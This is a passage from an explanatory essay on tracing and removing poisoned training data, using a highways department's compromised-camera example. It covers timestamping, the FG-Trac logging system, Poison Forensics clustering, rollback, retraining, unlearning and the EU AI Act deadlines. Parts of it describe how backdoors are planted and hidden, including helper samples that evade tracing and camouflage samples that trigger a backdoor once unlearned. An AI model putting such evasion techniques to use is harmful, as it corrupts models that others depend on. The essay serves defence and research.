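| Transformation records | Files made from those originals | 4,000 small versions and 600 crops |
| Dataset manifests | Training, validation and test sets that list any of these files | Four datasets |
| Training records | Checkpoints trained on those datasets | Models A and B, and 40 checkpoints saved along the way |
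| Model records | Models fine-tuned from those checkpoints, and labels they produced | The neighbouring county's model and 12,000 automatic labels |

The last row is easy to forget. If model B labelled new photographs, it may have repeated a mistake it learned from the thief, and a later dataset may now contain genuine pictures from uncompromised cameras with the wrong labels. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a more extreme case, in which a company discovers nine months after release that its coding agent was compromised. Its customers can't tell which of the agent's code is safe, so they have to rewrite all of it.

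If a programmer made the 600 crops by hand and didn't record it, the department can't use their hashes to trace them to the originals. It can still look for the crops by perceptual hash. Perceptual hashes are a poor way to decide which pictures to accept, but here a false match only means that someone has to check a picture again.

An organization should move suspect files out of its datasets without deleting them, because investigators may need them to find out what the attacker was trying to teach the model.

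### Dating the theft

Photographs that the camera signed before the theft are still good, so how much the department loses depends on when the theft happened. The department probably won't know the exact day, but it may know the last day on which the key was still safe. If a worker serviced the camera on day 310 and found its seals intact, the 3,100 photographs signed by then are trustworthy and the 900 signed later are suspect. Model B learned from 700 of the suspect photographs, and model A learned from none. Without that inspection, all 4,000 photographs and both models would be suspect. The same is true if the thief might have got in remotely through the firmware, which would leave the seals intact, or if the fault was there from the start, as in the Nikon cameras.

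The date inside a signature can't show whether a photograph was signed before or after the camera's key was stolen, because a thief with the key can backdate a signature. A picture forged on day 370 and dated day 120 would look the same as one the camera signed on day 120.

The department's arrival log would show that the picture came in on day 370. The department can rely on that date if no intruder has edited the log. The neighbouring county receives the dataset later, so it would have to trust the department about the date.

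A timestamp authority, an outside service with its own clock and signing key, can give the county independent evidence. The department sends it the hash of the camera's signature, and the authority adds the time, signs the two together and returns the result, called a timestamp token. A token from day 120 shows that the signature existed by that day, which was before the theft. On day 370, the thief can only get a token dated day 370.

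The timestamp token has to cover the camera's signature as well as the picture. If it covered only the picture, an attacker could get a forged picture timestamped on day 120, steal the camera's key months later, and then use it to sign the picture.

The department's 500 cameras send about 5,000 photographs a day. Instead of getting a token for each one, the department can put each day's signatures in a Merkle tree and have the authority timestamp the root. Proving that a signature is in the tree takes 13 hashes, or 416 bytes.

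The department then has to trust the authority, whose own key someone could steal. A public log avoids relying on one key. The department publishes each day's root in a log that allows only additions, and outsiders keep copies. To backdate a signature, the thief would have to alter the root for day 120 in everyone's copy. The department could use both methods, since each adds only a few hundred bytes a day.

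A signature from a revoked key should be accepted only if independent evidence shows that the signature existed by the last day the key was known to be safe. A genuine photograph from day 309 that was delayed on the mobile network until day 312 will fail this test, but that is a small loss.

### Sample-level records with FG-Trac

The training records in the table connect whole datasets to models, but they don't show when a particular photograph was used or how much it mattered. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) describes FG-Trac, a system that records both for every sample.

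FG-Trac identifies each person or other source of data by a hash of their name or number. It logs whether each sample went into the training, validation or test set, and when the program processed it and for which model version. For models that combine several kinds of data, it can also log how much weight the model gave each kind. The department could treat camera 114 as a source and retrieve its whole history with one query.

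FG-Trac also estimates how much each training sample affected a given prediction. At selected checkpoints, it calculates

influence of sample j on prediction i = sum over checkpoints c of g<sub>c</sub>(i) · g<sub>c</sub>(j)

where g<sub>c</sub>(i) is the gradient for sample i at checkpoint c. If two gradients point in similar directions, training on one sample also improves the model's prediction for the other, and the score is positive. With gradients of (3, 1) and (2, −1), for example, the product is 6 − 1 = 5. A negative score means that the samples pull the model in opposite directions. In one test, a picture of a deer had scores of about 9 to 12 for other deer and about −1.6 for frogs, cats and horses.

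To stop anyone from rewriting the logs, FG-Trac combines them in a Merkle tree and periodically writes the root to a blockchain, a public ledger in which each block contains the hash of the previous one. The logs stay private, but an auditor with permission can request the entries under one identifier and check them against the public root. The ledger also shows that the entries existed by the time the root was published.

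Chen and colleagues tested FG-Trac on a small image network trained on CIFAR-10 and on a larger model that predicts autism or ADHD from brain scans and patient details.

| Test | Samples | Time per training pass without FG-Trac | With FG-Trac | Size of logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 60,000 | 9.31 s | 9.47 s | 1.2 GB |
| Autism data | 871 | 0.53 s | 1.31 s | 1.1 GB |
| ADHD data | 582 | 0.28 s | 0.83 s | 0.5 GB |

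The image network took less than 2% longer to train, while the medical model took 2.5 to 2.9 times as long. The medical model's passes originally lasted under a second, so the ratios may not predict the slowdown on larger jobs well. Accuracy hardly changed in any of the tests, and every recalculated root matched the ledger. The logs should grow in proportion to the number of samples, so two million photographs would need about 40 GB over the same 100 passes.

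The influence scores take the most computation, because the program needs a gradient for every training sample at every checkpoint it uses. They are also untested for finding poisoned data, since none of the experiments included any. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FG-Trac can't stop an operator from switching off the logging before the root reaches the ledger. The department can rely on its own logs, but the county would want hardware attestation that the logging code ran.

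### Tracing poison from a wrong answer

Everything so far assumes that somebody noticed the open casing. Often the first sign of trouble will be a mistake by the model, such as model B calling a lorry with a green triangle a car. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) starts from one such mistake and traces it back to the training samples that caused it.

Shan and colleagues first tried influence functions, an older way of scoring training samples one at a time. On a simple CIFAR-10 backdoor, these identified the poison with less than 69% accuracy by either of two measures, and on the much larger ImageNet, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four GPUs. They explain that poisoned samples work as a group, so each one contributes too little to measure well. FG-Trac uses a different formula but also scores samples one at a time, which is a reason to be cautious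 about it here.

Their own method eliminates innocent samples in groups:

1. For each training sample, calculate how the last layer of the model would change if it had to forget that sample, meaning that it gave every possible label the same probability.
2. Sort the samples into two clusters according to these changes.
3. For each cluster, briefly retrain the model to forget that cluster while remembering everything else.
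4. Show the altered model the input that the original got wrong. If it is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, the cluster is innocent and the investigator sets it aside.
5. Split what is left into two new clusters and repeat until no more can be removed.

For the CIFAR-10 backdoor, the original model's average loss on the wrong answer was 0.09, or about 91% confidence. Forgetting an innocent cluster lowered the loss to 0.02, or about 98% confidence, because poison then made up a larger share of the remaining data. Forgetting a poisoned cluster raised it to 6.91, or about 0.1% confidence. This gap is wide enough that the test in step 4 is unlikely to misclassify a cluster.

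The next table shows results for five of the nine combinations of attack and dataset, each averaged over 1,000 mistakes. Precision is the share of flagged samples that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned samples that the method flagged.

| Attack | Training samples | Precision | Recall | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square, false labels (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
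| Optimised trigger, false labels (faces) | 2.6 million | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
| Real glasses as trigger, false labels (faces) | 762 | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
| Correct labels, no trigger (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 |
| Correct labels, with trigger (malware files) | 600,000 | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

Tran and colleagues' outlier filter, adapted for the same task, had 43% precision on the glasses and 2% on the malware. One GPU processed the larger face dataset, which is about the size of the department's collection, in three and a half hours.

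These results are impressive, but the attacks with false labels poisoned 10% of the training data, which would be 200,000 of the department's two million photographs. The correct-label attacks used fewer poisoned samples and the method still found them, although on CIFAR-10 it needed about eleven rounds of clustering instead of three. It is unclear how well the method would work with only 300 poisoned photographs in two million.

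Shan and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method, giving the attacker full knowledge of it. They made the poisoned samples' effects on the model look more like those of clean ones, split the poison into two dissimilar groups, and built one input that triggered two separate backdoors. They also added "helper" samples to fill the gap between clean and poisoned clusters. With 10,000 helpers in the larger face dataset, precision fell from 99.8% to 94.1%, somewhat more than the "less than 4%" that the paper's overview gives as the worst case. But the attack's success rate also fell, from 99.8% to 21%, and with 15,000 helpers the attack stopped working. The method's main strength seems to be that it groups samples by their effect on the model, so poison that is hard to group tends not to work.

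The method can also show whether poisoning was involved. If making the model forget either of the first two clusters affects the wrong answer, the mistake probably has another cause. In tests on ordinary errors and on inputs altered to fool a clean model, the method never wrongly identified the training data as the cause.

Even a highly precise method can flag many clean samples in a large dataset. On ImageNet, with about 128,000 poisoned pictures, 99.1% precision means that the method flagged about 1,150 clean ones. The department shouldn't accuse a supplier over a handful of flagged photographs. Shan and colleagues also warn of "false flag" attacks, in which someone crafts a mistake that leads investigators to an innocent supplier, and they want a person to confirm any result. Investigators can use flagged samples to identify a culprit only if the provenance records are sound, which signatures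 help ensure. Later research extends tracing to federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2025), Jia, Fang and colleagues look for the devices that sent the poison.

The biggest limitation of tracing poisoned data from a model's mistakes is that somebody has to notice a mistake first. If an attacker has planted a backdoor but not yet triggered it, investigators have no mistake to trace.

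### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

The quickest remedy is to go back from model B to model A, which was not trained on any suspect photographs. The department can do this within the hour, but it loses whatever model B learned from 80 more days of photographs.

Going back to a checkpoint from model B's own training run would rarely help. The training program shuffled 1.9 million photographs, 700 of them suspect, and processed them in batches of 64. On average, the first suspect photograph would appear around the 42nd of nearly 30,000 batches in the first pass, so practically every saved checkpoint comes after it. A checkpoint trained on only two or three suspect photographs would probably be harmless, but nobody has established a safe number. Earlier checkpoints are more useful when a developer trains in stages and the bad data arrived in a late stage.

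### Retraining without the suspect data

The department can also remove the suspect photographs and train a new model from scratch. Retraining is affordable for a lorry detector but extremely expensive for a large language model.

Retraining a model without the poisoned samples removes the harm only if the defender finds nearly all of them. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports experiments with 1% of the training data manipulated. Retraining without 80% of the manipulated samples didn't remove the harm, because the model learned it again from the other 20%. Schoepf and Foster (2024) give the same reason in *Potion* for not treating retraining as the gold standard for removing poison, although researchers treat it as one for deleting private data. As with filtering, an attacker who needs only a fixed number of samples can plant extra ones to make up for those the defender finds.

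With good provenance records, the department can largely avoid this problem. It doesn't have to decide which of the 900 suspect photographs are forgeries, because it can drop them all and lose less than 0.05% of its data. This would fail only if the thief had also poisoned photographs from another source.

### Approximate unlearning

If a model is too expensive to retrain, a developer might try machine unlearning, which adjusts the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain samples. One approach trains the model a little further to make it worse on the unwanted samples while keeping it accurate on the rest. Most of these methods come from privacy research on requests to delete personal data, where the company knows exactly which samples to remove.

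Machine unlearning methods have done badly at removing the effects of poisoned data. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025) conclude that the methods are not yet "ready for prime time" and offer little benefit over retraining. *The Unseen Threat* (2026), which reviews that work, describes traces of the attack that stay in the model's internal features and in the boundaries it draws between classes. Its own experiments used only clean data, but testing on slightly altered inputs still distinguished unlearned models from retrained ones. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing methods get worse rapidly when the defender has identified less than 80% of the manipulated data.

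Identifying every poisoned sample doesn't guarantee that its effects can be removed from the model. *MUBox* (2025) gave several removal methods the complete list of poisoned samples and found that the results depended heavily on the kind of attack and its settings. One method handled 2,500 false labels in CIFAR-10 but reduced the model's general accuracy when removing 5,000.

Selective Synaptic Dampening shrinks the parameters that matter much more to the unwanted samples than to the rest. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* found that it could remove a simple backdoor when the defender knew only 10% of the poisoned samples, presumably because a fixed trigger depends on a fairly small set of parameters. It beat full retraining, which is unusual. It also made the model less accurate, but Schoepf and Foster's improved version reduced the average loss in accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. These results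 are encouraging, though I would want to see the method work on subtler triggers before relying on it.

Unlearning can also activate a backdoor. In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026), the attacker supplies two kinds of correctly labelled samples. One kind creates the backdoor, and the other is camouflage that suppresses it, so the model passes its tests. When the developer unlearns the camouflage, the backdoor becomes active. The attack worked with several unlearning methods on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet. The vendor of the snow scenes could attempt it by asking the department to delete 500 pictures for privacy reasons. Retraining without those 500 would presumably have the same effect. The department would be safer removing everything from that vendor, and it should retest a model after any deletion.

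The choice is fairly easy for camera 114. The department should go back to model A today and retrain without the 900 photographs rather than try unlearning. The choice is harder for a company with a large language model, which would probably have to go back to an earlier checkpoint and retrain from there.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will make some of this a legal duty for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires such systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter how they behave. Their safeguards must include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning. The article doesn't mention signatures, timestamps or any other particular technique, but a developer who can't find the data from a compromised source would struggle to show that they can respond to or resolve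 an attack.

The duty doesn't apply yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as safety components in road traffic management, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have EU safety rules, listed in Annex I. The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard, on quality management, has been published.

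If the highways department were in Ireland, a detector meant to prevent accidents, for instance by keeping lorries off a weak bridge, might count as high-risk. A system in use before the rules apply is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design stays the same.
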